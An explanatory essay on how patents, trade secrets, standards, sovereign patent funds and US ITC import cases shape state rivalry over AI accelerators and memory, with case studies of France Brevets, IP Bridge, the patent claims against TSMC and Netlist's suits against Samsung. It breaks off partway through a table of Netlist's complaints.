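# Patents and technical standards as instruments of state rivalry over AI hardware

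## Who owns the ideas inside an AI chip, and what can a state do with them?

Patents, trade secrets and technical standards determine who may make an electronic product, who owes money to whom, and how one company's parts fit another's. AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, depend on all three. Most disputes over them are commercial, but governments, especially in the United States, China and Europe, have begun to use these rights and standards in their rivalry over AI hardware, or to accuse one another of doing so. Telling a government's move from a company's requires some knowledge of both the law and the hardware.

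### Patents and trade secrets

A patent is an exclusive right over an invention, which a government grants in return for publication. The applicant must describe the invention well enough for a person with ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it, and must write "claims" that define what the right covers. Protection generally lasts 20 years from the filing date, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. In a dispute, a court compares the product with the claims, so patent lawyers often argue over the meaning of single words.

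A patent's owner can stop others from making, using, selling or importing the invention. This right to exclude does not give the owner permission to make the invention. Suppose Company A patents a way of stacking memory chips, and Company B patents a better way of cooling such stacks. Each company then needs a licence from the other to sell stacks cooled that way. WIPO points out that even an ordinary laptop can involve hundreds of inventions, so large manufacturers often sign cross-licences, in which each lets the other use its patents.

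Patents are territorial, so each one applies only in the country or region whose office granted it. A US patent covers chips that someone makes, sells or uses in the United States, or imports into it, but not a chip that a Chinese company makes in China and installs in a Chinese data centre. To stop that, the owner would need to enforce a Chinese patent in a Chinese court.

Companies therefore file patents where they expect to find factories, customers or rivals. ip fray's *TSMC patent filing strategy* describes TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, as "all-in" on the United States, with only a "token presence" in Germany. A TSMC joint venture is building a factory in Dresden, with mass production due in late 2027, and TSMC may file more in Germany once the factory opens.

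A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it, and that its holder takes real steps to protect. Unlike a patent, it needs no application and has no expiry date, but the law does not protect it against a competitor who works it out independently. Secrecy suits manufacturing because a rival can buy a finished chip and study its circuits, but cannot easily work out the hundreds of process settings used to make it. TrendForce (2025), citing Taiwan's *Liberty Times*, reports that TSMC relies mainly on trade secrets because a patent would oblige it to publish its methods.

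TSMC describes patents and trade secrets as "dual tracks". By the end of 2025 it held almost 79,000 patents worldwide, and its staff had entered 656,387 trade secrets in an internal register since 2013. The figures are hard to compare because only TSMC has reviewed the register, whereas every patent has been through an examiner. But they suggest that much of the company's knowledge does not appear in any patent database.

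### One accelerator and its many owners

Nvidia's Rubin GPU shows how these rights accumulate in one product. It is the company's current chip for training and running large models, and Nvidia has described the wider Vera Rubin platform as "ramping into full production". Each GPU has two pieces of silicon, or dies, with a total of 336 billion transistors, plus 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

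Nvidia designs AI chips but owns no factory that could make them. Its *2026 Annual Report* lists patents, trademarks, trade secrets, non-disclosure agreements and licences as the company's main protections. The patents expire between March 2026 and June 2045. Nvidia also paid Groq, another chip designer, to license Groq's technology, and a chip named Groq 3 is now in the same system as the Rubin GPU.

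Vera, the general-purpose processor beside the GPU, uses the architecture of Arm, a British company. Arm's main business is design IP, ready-made circuit designs that other companies build into their own chips. Customers typically pay for a multi-year licence and then a royalty on every chip that contains Arm's work. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) reports revenue of $4.92 billion for the year to March 2026 and names Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon's cloud business among the customers.

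A patent licence is a promise not to sue, while under a design licence the supplier hands over working designs and keeps supplying newer ones. A design supplier can therefore cut off a customer by stopping deliveries, without having to go to court as a patent owner would.

The next step is the foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia uses TSMC and Samsung, and TSMC makes Rubin on its 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts TSMC's share of advanced chip fabrication at about 90%. TSMC owns the process, and it has patented parts of it and keeps much of the rest secret. To help customers design for the process, TSMC and its partners offer a library of around 93,000 ready-made circuit blocks. Using those blocks makes it harder for a customer to move to another foundry, regardless of patents.

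Shared standards matter most for memory. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked vertically beside the processor. Nvidia can and does buy HBM from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung because all three follow specifications from JEDEC, the standards body for memory chips. The current version, HBM4, dates from April 2025. According to JEDEC's announcement, each HBM4 stack has a 2,048-bit connection to the processor, 32 independent channels and up to 16 layers of memory, and can transfer up to 2 terabytes of data per second. An Nvidia employee chairs the subcommittee responsible for the standard, and all three memory makers took part in the work.

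The standard defines how a stack connects to a processor but leaves each manufacturer to work out how to thin, bond and cool the layers. Those methods are well suited to protection by patents and trade secrets. Rubin's memory also runs well above JEDEC's figure, at 22 terabytes per second across eight stacks, or about 2.75 per stack. A supplier that only met the standard would probably not win Nvidia's order.

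Packaging joins the processor dies and the memory stacks. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places them on one base with very fine wiring. CoWoS is a proprietary service, but TSMC's design tools for such packages already support a shared specification, IEEE P3537.

Packaging and memory were also the bottlenecks in the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM memory supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. The figures are approximate because Epoch AI estimates chip shipments largely from revenue. If they are roughly right, a legal order against HBM would hurt AI developers more than an order of the same size against processor dies, because there was almost no spare HBM.

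The network links come last. Inside a rack, Nvidia's NVLink connects 72 Rubin GPUs so that they behave as a single accelerator. Nvidia controls NVLink and decides who may connect to it. In its 2026 fiscal year, it partly opened NVLink with a product that lets other chip designers connect their own processors. Data travels between racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet, shared standards that many companies' equipment follows.

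Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres with help from other companies. Broadcom has long helped develop Google's chips, and Epoch AI names Marvell and Alchip as partners on Amazon's. No company or country owns all the ideas in a modern accelerator.

### Standards and the promise to license

A standard is a technical specification that companies agree on so that their products work together. The engineers who write it come from companies that hold patents, and they often propose methods that their employers have patented. Once the committee adopts a standard that requires such a method, the patent on it is a standard-essential patent (SEP), and anyone who complies with the standard must either take a licence or infringe. IEEE, the engineering association behind Ethernet, advises its committees that a group that includes patented technology in its standard "may" have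 incorporated an essential patent. Usually nobody knows for certain whether a patent is essential until a court examines its claims.

Before a standards committee adopts a patented method, it can choose among several, so the patent's owner can charge only for the method's advantage over the alternatives. Once manufacturers have built factories around the standard, the owner could set its fee according to what it would cost them to leave the standard. Economists call this hold-up. Standards bodies try to prevent it by seeking a promise from patent owners to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, usually called RAND in American texts, including JEDEC's.

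JEDEC's *Patent Policy* shows how such a promise works. Companies that join a committee must disclose any patent claims they know of that might be essential, though they have no duty to search for them. They also agree in advance to license essential claims on RAND terms. An unwilling member can give notice and leave the committee within 120 days, but this does not release it from the promise for technology it proposed itself. The promise stays with the patent when it is sold, because each seller must bind the next buyer to it.

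The duties have two gaps. They bind only companies that take part in the committee concerned, so an outsider with an essential patent has promised nothing. They also call for a "reasonable" royalty without fixing the amount. When the two sides cannot agree, a court has to set the royalty, and some courts now set a worldwide rate.

In a statement for a case about memory modules, the US Federal Trade Commission said that RAND commitments "impose conditions on" the holders of essential patents, because those holders make the commitments. The users of a standard have made no matching promise, and patent owners complain that some users drag out negotiations to delay paying.

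A dispute between Samsung and Netlist, a small Californian company with memory patents, followed a typical pattern. Netlist claimed that anyone following certain JEDEC standards necessarily infringed its patents. Samsung asked a US court to declare that it did not infringe them. It also argued that, if the patents were essential to the standards, Netlist had broken its promise to license them on RAND terms. Calling a patent essential makes infringement easier to prove, but it also allows the accused company to invoke the patent owner's licensing promise.

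### Companies that own patents and make nothing

Patents can be bought and sold like other property, and their owners do not have to use them. A start-up that fails may have nothing left to sell but its patents. A manufacturer that leaves a line of business may hold thousands of patents on which it still pays renewal fees. Patent licensing firms buy such patents, or enforce them for a share of the proceeds, and earn their money from royalties and lawsuits. Critics call some of these firms patent trolls. Defenders say that an inventor without the money to sue a large manufacturer has few other ways to get paid.

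TSMC uses its patents for defence and in cross-licence negotiations, which works because most companies that might sue TSMC also make things that TSMC could sue over. Patent licensing firms are harder to deter because they have no products to countersue over. This would also make them attractive to a government that wanted to put pressure on foreign companies without exposing its own manufacturers. Some governments have set up sovereign patent funds, which buy, license and sometimes enforce patents with public money.

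### What a state can do

Most intellectual property cases begin with a private company that wants money or wants a competitor out of the market. WIPO places the main responsibility for finding and pursuing infringers on the patent owner, who may also settle or do nothing. In several countries, however, prosecutors can bring criminal charges over stolen trade secrets.

Export controls work differently, because a government can forbid a sale, or demand a licence for it, whoever owns the technology. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Nvidia had not infringed anyone's rights, and it had no opposing party to settle with. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, the government granted some licences that August, and the company made about $60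 million in H20 sales under them.

People often confuse patent rights with export controls because both can stop a chip from reaching a buyer. Shristi (2026) distinguishes them well in *The Politics of Owning Innovation*. Washington can regulate some foreign factories because they use American software, technology or equipment, even if no American company holds a patent on what those factories make.

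Within intellectual property itself, a state can play four roles.

A state can own patents or pay for them, through a state-owned chipmaker, a public university or a patent fund. In July 2026, for example, India's cabinet approved the second phase of its semiconductor programme, worth about $13.25 billion, which includes helping Indian start-ups patent their own chip designs. Shristi expects the patents to give India bargaining power with its Western partners, but does not mention that the start-ups would own them and could license or sell them to anyone unless the grants came with conditions.

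A state also decides what an inventor can patent, who may challenge a patent after grant, and whether a court can ban a product or only award money. Treaties limit this freedom somewhat. Members of the World Trade Organization must offer patents in all fields of technology for at least 20 years, according to guidance from the Jamaican intellectual property office, JIPO. A government therefore cannot openly abolish patents on foreign chips, but it has wide discretion over procedure.

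The state also decides patent cases, through its patent office, its courts and, in the United States, the International Trade Commission (ITC), which can bar infringing imports. This role is the easiest to misread. Every patent case comes before some state body, so that body's involvement proves very little. It becomes evidence of strategy if similar cases are decided differently depending on the parties' nationality, or if a political official intervenes.

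Finally, a state can use tariffs, investigations or a complaint at the World Trade Organization to retaliate against what it regards as another country's abuse of intellectual property. The penalty can fall on goods and companies that had no part in the original dispute.

### Three questions for every case

The roles overlap. A government may own a company, write the patent law that the company relies on and appoint the judges who hear its case. Three questions help to keep the evidence apart:

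1. Did a state own, fund or direct the claim?
2. Did a state change a rule or an outcome for strategic reasons?
3. Did anyone's access to AI hardware change?

On the first question, funding is weaker evidence than ownership, which is weaker than an instruction because state-owned companies also sue for ordinary commercial reasons. The second question is about motive, which governments seldom put in writing. Official statements and timing help, but a rule that hurts a rival may have been made for another reason. The third question is factual, and its answer doesn't depend on the other two. A state's carefully planned patent campaign can achieve nothing, and a private lawsuit can interrupt supply to half an industry.

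In July 2026 the ITC opened an investigation in Netlist's dispute with Samsung that could block imports of server memory and HBM, as reported by Hsiao (2026) in *As Trump pushes chips onshore, Netlist's ITC memory bid could keep Samsung, Nvidia offshore*. Hsiao notes that the case "runs parallel" to President Trump's campaign to bring chip production back to the United States, but the two efforts can serve the same end without being coordinated. Netlist is a private company that owns the patents and stands to collect the money, and the ITC acted under a trade law that long predates the AI boom. Opening an investigation doesn't stop shipments. If the ITC eventually bars the memory, companies that build AI servers will lose supply as surely as if a government had planned it, but the ban will have come from a private patent claim.

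## Do sovereign patent funds fight for their governments?

Netlist is suing over memory with its own patents and for its own profit, whereas a sovereign patent fund gets at least part of its money from a government. Between 2009 and 2016, governments in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China set up such funds, and several of the funds sued foreign companies. DEEP Centre's *Mobilizing National Innovation Assets* (2016), a Canadian think tank's study of the three most active funds, distinguishes these funds, which mostly acquire other people's patents, from the older practice of governments holding patents on inventions from their own laboratories.

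### Why governments started buying patents

Sovereign patent funds followed the model of American firms such as Intellectual Ventures, a patent licensing company that opened in 2000 and raised more than $5 billion from companies including Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia. Within ten years it was one of the five largest owners of US patents, and in 2009 it also began buying patents in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China. According to *Sovereign Patent Funds* (Nguyen, 2018), foreign governments set up their own funds because the rise of such firms alarmed them.

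Each government also had its own reasons. South Korea consistently paid more for foreign intellectual property than it earned from its own, and Samsung was fighting Apple in courts around the world. Japan earned more than it paid, but its electronics companies kept many patents purely for defence and seldom licensed them. According to Managing IP's *IP Bridge*, Japan also wanted to stop companies from selling patents too cheaply to foreign buyers. In France, many people believed that foreign companies were using French inventions without paying. Taiwan wanted to help its manufacturers defend themselves in patent suits abroad, and China's first big fund helped phone makers enter foreign markets.

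The aims of a sovereign patent fund can conflict. France Brevets, the French fund, had a target return of 8%, and a fund that has to earn money will license its patents to anyone who pays, including the foreign rivals of domestic companies. To keep those rivals out, a fund would have to refuse them a licence and ask a court to ban their products. DEEP Centre lists this kind of trade barrier among the possible uses of a fund, but only "in theory".

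### From public money to a lawsuit

A licensing fund usually picks an area of technology, gathers patents in it, negotiates with companies it believes are using the inventions, and collects royalties (Wada, 2025, *Patent Utilization Strategies*). France Brevets did all of this with near-field communication (NFC), the short-range radio link that phones use for contactless payment.

The French government and the public investment bank Caisse des Dépôts gave the patent fund France Brevets €100 million. The fund then agreed with Inside Secure, a French company with patents on near-field communication (NFC), to license those patents and share the royalties. It approached companies that used NFC chips and showed them charts that matched the patents' claims to their products. In late 2013 it formed a US company, NFC Technology, with an office in Marshall, Texas, where the federal court had a reputation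 for favouring patent owners. On 5 December 2013, France Brevets sued LG of South Korea and HTC of Taiwan in Germany, and NFC Technology sued them in Texas.

LG took a worldwide licence in August 2014. HTC kept litigating and lost in Germany, where France Brevets enforced a court order against several of its phones, including the HTC One M9. NFC Technology also sued Samsung in February 2015. By February 2016, the US patent office had found claims invalid in two of the three patents in that case, but Samsung took a licence a few months later.

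The funds also offer services other than filing lawsuits. South Korea's Intellectual Discovery ran a pool of patents that companies could subscribe to for protection against suits. Japan's IP Bridge works as an outside patent department for small companies, according to WIPO's *IP Bridge*, a profile from a 2023 interview. It bought one struggling bicycle maker's patents so that the owners no longer had to pay the renewal fees.

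### Three funds compared

Published figures for the funds' capital differ widely. DEEP Centre reports that IP Bridge started with $300 million, mostly from the Innovation Network Corporation of Japan (INCJ), a state-backed investment company. But *INCJ invests $27m in Japan patent fund* (Woodman, 2013) reported that INCJ had put in ¥2.75 billion, or about $28 million, plus just under $1 million for the firm managing the fund. The fund's eventual target was ¥30 billion, then about $300 million. DEEP Centre seems to have mistaken this target for the sum invested, in which case the Japanese state's initial contribution was about a tenth of what its study suggests.

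The table uses DEEP Centre's data except where it names another source.

| | Intellectual Discovery | France Brevets | IP Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and start | South Korea, 2010 | France, 2011 | Japan, 2013 |
| Early funding | $45 million; Nguyen gives $140 million from the state alone | €100 million | ¥2.75 billion from INCJ (Woodman) |
| Patents in its name | 1,428 | 150 | 1,238 |
| Share that are US patents | 82% | 48% | 92% |
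| Largest source | ETRI, a Korean research institute | Nemoptic, a bankrupt French display maker | Panasonic |
| Companies sued by early 2016 | Blizzard, Riot Games, Valve, Wargaming | LG, HTC, Samsung | TCL, Broadcom |

The patent counts are probably too low because they leave out most patents that affiliated companies hold, as well as patents that a fund may license to others but does not own. France Brevets usually worked with patents of this second kind. Intellectual Discovery itself claimed to have 3,800 patents.

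Because patents are territorial, where a fund holds them is better evidence of its purpose than how many it holds. DEEP Centre found no Japanese patents in IP Bridge's name. Panasonic had transferred its US patents to the fund and kept many of the foreign counterparts, including the Japanese ones. IP Bridge therefore could not have used this portfolio to keep foreign products out of Japan, but it could charge companies for selling in the United States, where patents tend to be worth the most.

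Intellectual Discovery was also much less aggressive than its critics feared. Its only known lawsuits by 2017 were about video games, and it brought them through a company called Game and Technology, whose exact link to the fund was unclear. The litigation moved from Texas to California and was dismissed three months later.

### The Taiwanese and Chinese funds

Taiwan's efforts centred on the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a semi-public body founded in 1973. In 2011 ITRI created IP Bank, a fund to help pay for Taiwanese companies' defence in foreign patent suits and to buy patents they might need. ITRI has litigated more actively than the Japanese or Korean funds. By the mid-2010s it held about 19,000 patents and had brought more than 15 suits against foreign companies, including LG and Samsung. But ITRI is a large research organisation, so many of its suits resemble a university's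 more than a patent buyer's.

China's Ruichuan fund began in 2014 with the declared aim of defending Chinese companies. It worked with the phone maker Xiaomi, the electronics maker TCL and the software company Kingsoft, and it recruited managers from Intellectual Ventures. Nguyen repeats a press report that the state gave Ruichuan $50 billion. That figure is very hard to believe, because two later funds, in Beijing and Sichuan, received about $245 million between them, and a trade magazine article that Nguyen also cites calls Ruichuan a "multi-million dollar" fund. Nguyen lists no lawsuits by any of the Chinese funds.

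### The chip cases

IP Bridge is the fund that has come closest to AI hardware. WIPO reports that the fund built up more than 700 semiconductor patents worldwide, mainly on manufacturing methods that apply to many kinds of chip. In February 2016 it sued Broadcom in Texas over six patents, five of which came from Panasonic, and it also sued in China. Broadcom helps Google develop its AI accelerators, so a fund with state money has sued an important company in the AI supply chain. But the two sides settled in 2017, when Broadcom took a licence, and Broadcom kept doing business with its customers.

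IP Bridge's patents were open to challenge despite its public backing. TSMC, which makes chips for Broadcom, filed six challenges against them at the US patent office through inter partes review, a procedure in which a challenger asks the office to cancel a granted patent. A foundry like TSMC has good reason to do this even if nobody has sued it, because a patent on a manufacturing method threatens its process whichever customer the patent owner sues.

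In March 2020 IP Bridge sued the HBM maker Micron, and in July 2023 the parties agreed to dismiss the case. Agreed dismissals often follow a settlement. This one left no ruling on who was right and no ban on Micron's memory.

There is little sign that any of the funds owns patents specific to accelerators, HBM or advanced packaging. WIPO mentions none at IP Bridge, and France Brevets concentrated on communications and displays. Some of IP Bridge's patents also predate HBM. About three quarters of its patents in 2016 came from Panasonic, some of them under the name Matsushita, which the company dropped in October 2008. Patents it applied for under that name are at least five years older than the first HBM standard and will expire by about 2028. Some could still matter to AI chips, because accelerators share many manufacturing steps with other chips.

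Private companies bring very similar cases. Mimir IP, a private South Korean patent licensing firm, sued Micron in 2024 over patents it had bought from SK Hynix, Micron's main Korean rival after Samsung. Selling patents to such a firm lets a manufacturer earn money from patents it does not need, without itself suing a rival that could sue back. If Intellectual Discovery had brought the same suit, many people would have seen a government attacking a foreign competitor of its national champion. A foreign defendant and patents from a domestic company are therefore weak evidence that a government is behind a suit.

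### Were the funds a form of trade protection?

The funds' most forceful critics are Lee-Makiyama and Messerlin (2014). In *Sovereign Patent Funds (SPFs)*, a policy brief from a European trade think tank, they argue that governments were turning patents into a new kind of trade defence, comparable to anti-dumping duties on unfairly cheap imports.

They point out that patents suit this purpose better than anti-dumping duties in some ways. Duties generally hit all of a country's producers, while a lawsuit can single out one company. Dumping is also hard to prove against companies from developed economies such as South Korea, but any patent holder can sue them for infringement. Within the European Union, the Commission decides on anti-dumping duties, so a national patent fund would give France back some of the power over trade it had handed to Brussels.

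Lee-Makiyama and Messerlin expected an arms race to follow. Every government would need a fund to protect its companies from the others' funds, and none would want to be the first to close its own. They expected middle-sized economies such as France, South Korea and Taiwan to lose, because China could outspend them. As an example, they cite a separate Chinese venture, also called IP Bank, which the China Development Bank and an Israeli private equity firm set up to buy Israeli patents. It managed $700 million in 2013.

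They also write that France Brevets and Intellectual Discovery "admit" to being retaliatory or discriminatory. Their example is France Brevets' suits against LG and HTC, but these show only whom the fund sued. It could have sued to get royalties, which it did get from LG.

Nguyen defends the funds by pointing out that France had no phone industry that competed with LG and HTC, so there was no "ailing national champion" for the suits to rescue. Nguyen adds that France Brevets and IP Bridge shared their royalties with the original patent owners, that no evidence had emerged of governments changing policy to harass foreign companies on a fund's behalf, and that the funds usually negotiated before suing. IP Bridge, for instance, sued TCL over patents essential to wireless standards only after TCL had ignored four letters. It won that case in 2021, and the two companies signed a wider agreement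 in 2023.

Parts of this defence are weaker than they look. Nguyen states that France Brevets never started any cases except those against LG and HTC, but DEEP Centre also records the suit that France Brevets' subsidiary brought against Samsung. Nguyen's evidence that the funds were reluctant to sue is also mostly a count of lawsuits, which misses threats that never reach a court. Licensing firms earn much of their money from such threats, which leave little public record.

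All the defendants DEEP Centre found were foreign, and lawsuits were becoming more frequent, with all three funds starting cases in 2015. Even so, it concluded that the label "state-sponsored patent trolls" was "likely overstated", because in most cases the funds had first tried to negotiate in good faith. A fund that gets most of its patents from domestic companies, and means to help such companies, is unlikely to sue them, so its defendants would be mostly foreign whether it wanted to hurt foreigners or just to make money.

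A government that believed another country's fund was harming its industry could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). It would have to show that a government or "public body" had made a financial contribution, and that this contribution gave a benefit to particular companies or industries. It would also have to prove harm to its own industry. Nguyen thinks that the funds could meet most of the conditions for a subsidy, and that France Brevets was the most likely to count as a public body because all its capital came from the state. Harm would be harder to prove, since a company that pays a royalty for a valid patent is paying what it owes.

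The evidence favours Nguyen's account of what the funds did, though Lee-Makiyama and Messerlin were right that such funds could serve as trade weapons. Governments provided much of the money, but there is no public record of a minister choosing a defendant. The court order against HTC's phones, which had nothing to do with AI, came closest to a trade barrier.

### How the funds faded

The arms race between sovereign patent funds did not happen. In 2022 France decided to wind up its fund, France Brevets, even though Lee-Makiyama and Messerlin had seen little incentive for any government to dismantle its fund alone.

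In South Korea the state lost interest much earlier. Intellectual Discovery's budget fell sharply from late 2014, when responsibility for it passed from the trade ministry to the patent office. Its chief executive, Kwang-Jun Kim, resigned in 2016 after disagreeing with the fund's public backers over money and direction. Kim had wanted to take the fund private, partly so that it could work with foreign companies and other patent licensing firms. The government did exercise control over the fund, but this made it less active.

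IP Bridge has moved into the private sector, as its first chief executive had said it eventually should. In July 2024 Daiwa Securities Group, one of Japan's largest brokerages, named IP Bridge among its group companies and said it helps start-ups with intellectual property strategy. Daiwa did not give the size of its stake. INCJ was supposed to try to sell all its holdings by the end of March 2025, according to *令和4年度株式会社INCJの業務の実績評価について*, the Japanese economy ministry's review of INCJ for the 2022 fiscal year. If INCJ met that deadline, it no longer owns any shares in IP Bridge.

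The Japanese government is still interested in unused patents, but now it talks mainly about start-ups. METI's *知財権集約ビジネス事例集* (2025), a collection of case studies, covers businesses that find unused patents in large companies, universities and public laboratories and pass them to firms that can use them. METI estimates that businesses do not use about 10% to 15% of the patents held in Japan.

### Buying the company instead

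Governments have spent far more on shares in chip companies than on patents. Japan began buying such shares in September 2013, two months after the patent fund IP Bridge launched, when INCJ invested ¥138.35 billion in Renesas, a struggling maker of the small control chips used in cars. That was about 50 times what INCJ had put into IP Bridge. METI's accounts show that most of INCJ's money went into companies, although Nguyen counts it as a sovereign patent fund with billions of dollars behind it.

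State direction is also easier to see in the Renesas investment than in any of the patent lawsuits. When INCJ sold part of its stake in 2022, the economy minister told it to work closely with the ministry on future sales and to keep in mind what Japan's whole semiconductor industry should look like. The minister had no comment on several of INCJ's other sales that year.

A government can also buy a company partly to keep its patents at home. INCJ bid against Taiwan's Foxconn for Sharp, the Japanese display maker. Nguyen writes that one reason was to keep Sharp's more than 50,000 patents out of foreign hands. Foxconn won and acquired the patents along with the company.

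The largest recent example is the US government's stake in Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Intel designs processors and runs its own factories, and its foundry business competes with TSMC. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with it on most matters.

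Shareholdings have replaced only part of what the patent funds did. Unlike a collection of patents, they can keep a company out of foreign ownership and pay for new factories. But a shareholder does not own the company's patents, so it cannot license them or sue over them. Licensing and lawsuits have gone back to private firms such as Mimir and, increasingly, IP Bridge.

State shareholdings revive one worry about the funds. Nguyen noted that a government with a patent fund could own patents while its officials ruled on disputes about them. The US government now has a similar conflict of interest, because Intel is often a party to patent cases before the US patent office and other federal bodies, and the government, as a shareholder, gains financially when Intel wins.

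## How can a patent case stop AI chips at the US border?

The International Trade Commission (ITC) is an independent federal agency that decides patent cases and can bar infringing imports under Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930. It cannot award damages, so patent owners who want compensation for past infringement usually sue in an ordinary court as well. But most AI accelerators and their memory are made in Asia, so an import ban could shut a company out of the American market, and companies will often pay a great deal to remove that risk.

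In 2025 and 2026, patent owners asked the US International Trade Commission to bar imports of TSMC's most advanced chips and of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and Micron. All three manufacturers settled before a ruling. The German chipmaker Infineon won an import ban against a Chinese maker of power chips, which AI data centres use, but the ban left the Chinese company's current products on sale.

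### From complaint to import ban

A case starts with a complaint, in which the patent owner names the companies it accuses (the respondents) and the products it wants to keep out. The ITC then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, inviting comments on how a ban would affect the public. The agency typically asks whether American-made goods could replace the banned ones, whether suppliers could make enough replacements "within a commercially reasonable time", and what the effect on consumers would be. The commissioners then vote on whether to open an investigation, without yet deciding whether anyone has infringed.

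Because Section 337 is a trade law, the patent owner must also prove that the patent supports an American industry. The technical prong of this test requires a product covered by at least one claim of the patent. The economic prong requires significant spending on that product in the United States, for example on factories, staff or research. Patent owners can count their licensees' spending, so a patent licensing firm can still qualify. In March 2025 a federal appeals court made the economic prong easier to meet by ruling in *Lashify v. ITC* that spending on sales, marketing and distribution staff also counts.

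An administrative law judge hears the evidence and issues an initial determination on infringement, validity and the domestic industry. The commissioners can adopt, change or reject it. They have 45 days from the start of a case to set a target date for finishing it (USITC, 2025).

If the Commission finds a violation, it must bar the goods unless the public interest weighs against a ban. It considers how a ban would affect public health and welfare, competition in the US economy, American production of similar goods, and consumers. It has very rarely refused a ban on these grounds.

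The usual remedy is a limited exclusion order, under which customs blocks the respondents' infringing goods. In 2008, in *Kyocera v. ITC*, an appeals court ruled that such an order cannot block other companies' products that contain the infringing part. Broadcom had won an order over Qualcomm's chips, and the ITC had extended it to phones from companies that Broadcom had not accused. Since then, a patent owner who wants to block servers as well as the chips inside them has had to name the server makers as respondents. A general exclusion order covers everyone's infringing goods, but to get one, the patent owner must show that a limited order would be easy to evade, or that infringement is widespread and hard to trace to its source. The ITC can also issue a cease and desist order, which bars a respondent from selling stock already in the United States.

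The orders take effect at once, but for 60 days the president can disapprove them for policy reasons. The president has delegated this power to the US Trade Representative. During those 60 days, respondents can keep importing if they post a bond, and the patent owner can claim the money if the order becomes final.

Disapproval is rare. The first since 1987 came in August 2013, when the Trade Representative, Michael Froman, overturned an order against older iPhones and iPads that Samsung had won with a standard-essential patent. Froman was concerned about hold-up by patent owners who had promised to license on FRAND terms. South Korea's trade ministry voiced concern, and two months later Froman let stand an order that Apple had won against Samsung. Apple's patents were not essential to any standard, though the decision looked like favouritism. A US government that wanted to protect a strategic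 import could use the same power openly, without influencing the judge or the commissioners.

### Five patents against TSMC

The most serious recent threat to imports of AI accelerators came from five patents that once belonged to United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), TSMC's smaller rival in Taiwan. Longitude Licensing and Marlin Semiconductor, both of Dublin, acquired the patents from UMC in 2021. On 18 February 2025 they filed an ITC complaint against TSMC and several of its customers, including Apple, Broadcom and Qualcomm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Republican lawmakers urge federal agency to block imports of infringing TSMC chips*, both companies are subsidiaries of IPValue Management, a patent licensing firm owned by Vector Capital, a San Francisco private equity company.

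The complainants asked for a limited exclusion order against chips that TSMC made abroad on its 7-nanometre and smaller processes, and against products containing those chips. They left out x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD sell for personal computers and servers. The request still covered nearly all current AI accelerators, but the complaint did not name Nvidia or Google. An order could have blocked imports of TSMC's processors as separate chips, whoever had bought them. Under the *Kyocera* ruling, it probably could not have blocked a finished Nvidia server that another company had assembled abroad.

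The ITC opened the investigation (337-TA-1443) in March 2025. A month later, a Texas court paused a companion lawsuit to wait for the result. Over the following months, Longitude and Marlin narrowed the case by withdrawing 50 patent claims before the judge held a hearing in February 2026.

As the judge's ruling approached, two Democratic senators from Arizona, Ruben Gallego and Mark Kelly, and Representative Greg Stanton warned the ITC that a ban could disrupt chip production, AI development and defence systems. Four Republicans from Montana, Kansas and Ohio then wrote to the ITC's chair, urging the commission to block any infringing chips. They argued that strategically important companies should not get special treatment. Hsiao (2026) reported the letter on 11 June in *US lawmakers push ITC to enforce patent case involving TSMC*.

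The Arizona Democrats had a local reason to speak up because TSMC has committed about $165 billion to its factories in their state. A ban would not have applied to chips made there, and it would have given TSMC another reason to move production to the United States, as the US government wanted. Arizona's senators still opposed it, presumably because they thought it would hurt TSMC more than it would help their state.

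Taiwanese officials had no formal role in the case, but Taiwan's economics ministry pledged to support TSMC, Chuang (2026) reported on 12 June in *TSMC hit by US patent suit, Taiwan ministry pledges support*. Four days later, the head of Taiwan's patent office, Liao Cheng-wei, said he suspected that Longitude and Marlin were "patent trolls", according to Focus Taiwan's *Two firms accusing TSMC suspected of being 'patent trolls'* (2026).

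By then the parties were already settling. The judge approved Apple's settlement on 16 June. On 10 July the judge postponed the ruling on infringement to 7 August and the Commission's target date to 8 December. On 14 July TSMC and its accusers asked to end the case, and the judge agreed on 5 August, two days before the ruling was due. The Commission closed the investigation on 3 September. According to USITC's *Notice of a Commission Determination Not to Review an Initial Determination*, the settlement ended the whole case because all the remaining respondents were alleged to be TSMC's customers. The terms are confidential, and the ITC never ruled on whether TSMC had infringed.

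A similar case in 2019 ended much faster. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, asked the ITC to bar Nvidia and Apple chips that TSMC had made. TSMC countersued, and within two months the two foundries dropped all their claims and signed a ten-year cross-licence. Longitude and Marlin make nothing that TSMC could countersue over, which probably helps explain why that dispute lasted 17 months.

No state owned or directed the claim against TSMC. The patents had come from a Taiwanese company, which makes it hard to see the case as an American attack on Taiwan's chip industry. American and Taiwanese politicians lobbied in public, with no sign that this changed the outcome. Nobody lost access to chips, and TSMC and Apple probably paid for licences. If they did, the lasting effect was that money went to a private equity company's subsidiary.

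### Netlist against the memory makers

Netlist's cases threatened memory, a scarcer part of the AI supply chain. The Californian company filed four ITC complaints within a year, first over Samsung's memory and then over Micron's.

| Complaint | Investigation | Memory it accused | Customers it named | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 337-TA-1472 | Samsung DDR5 modules and HBM | Google, Supermicro | Settled August 2026 |
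| June 2026 | 337-TA-1511 | Samsung DDR5 modules and HBM | Google, Supermicro, Nvidia, Broadcom | Settled August 2026 |
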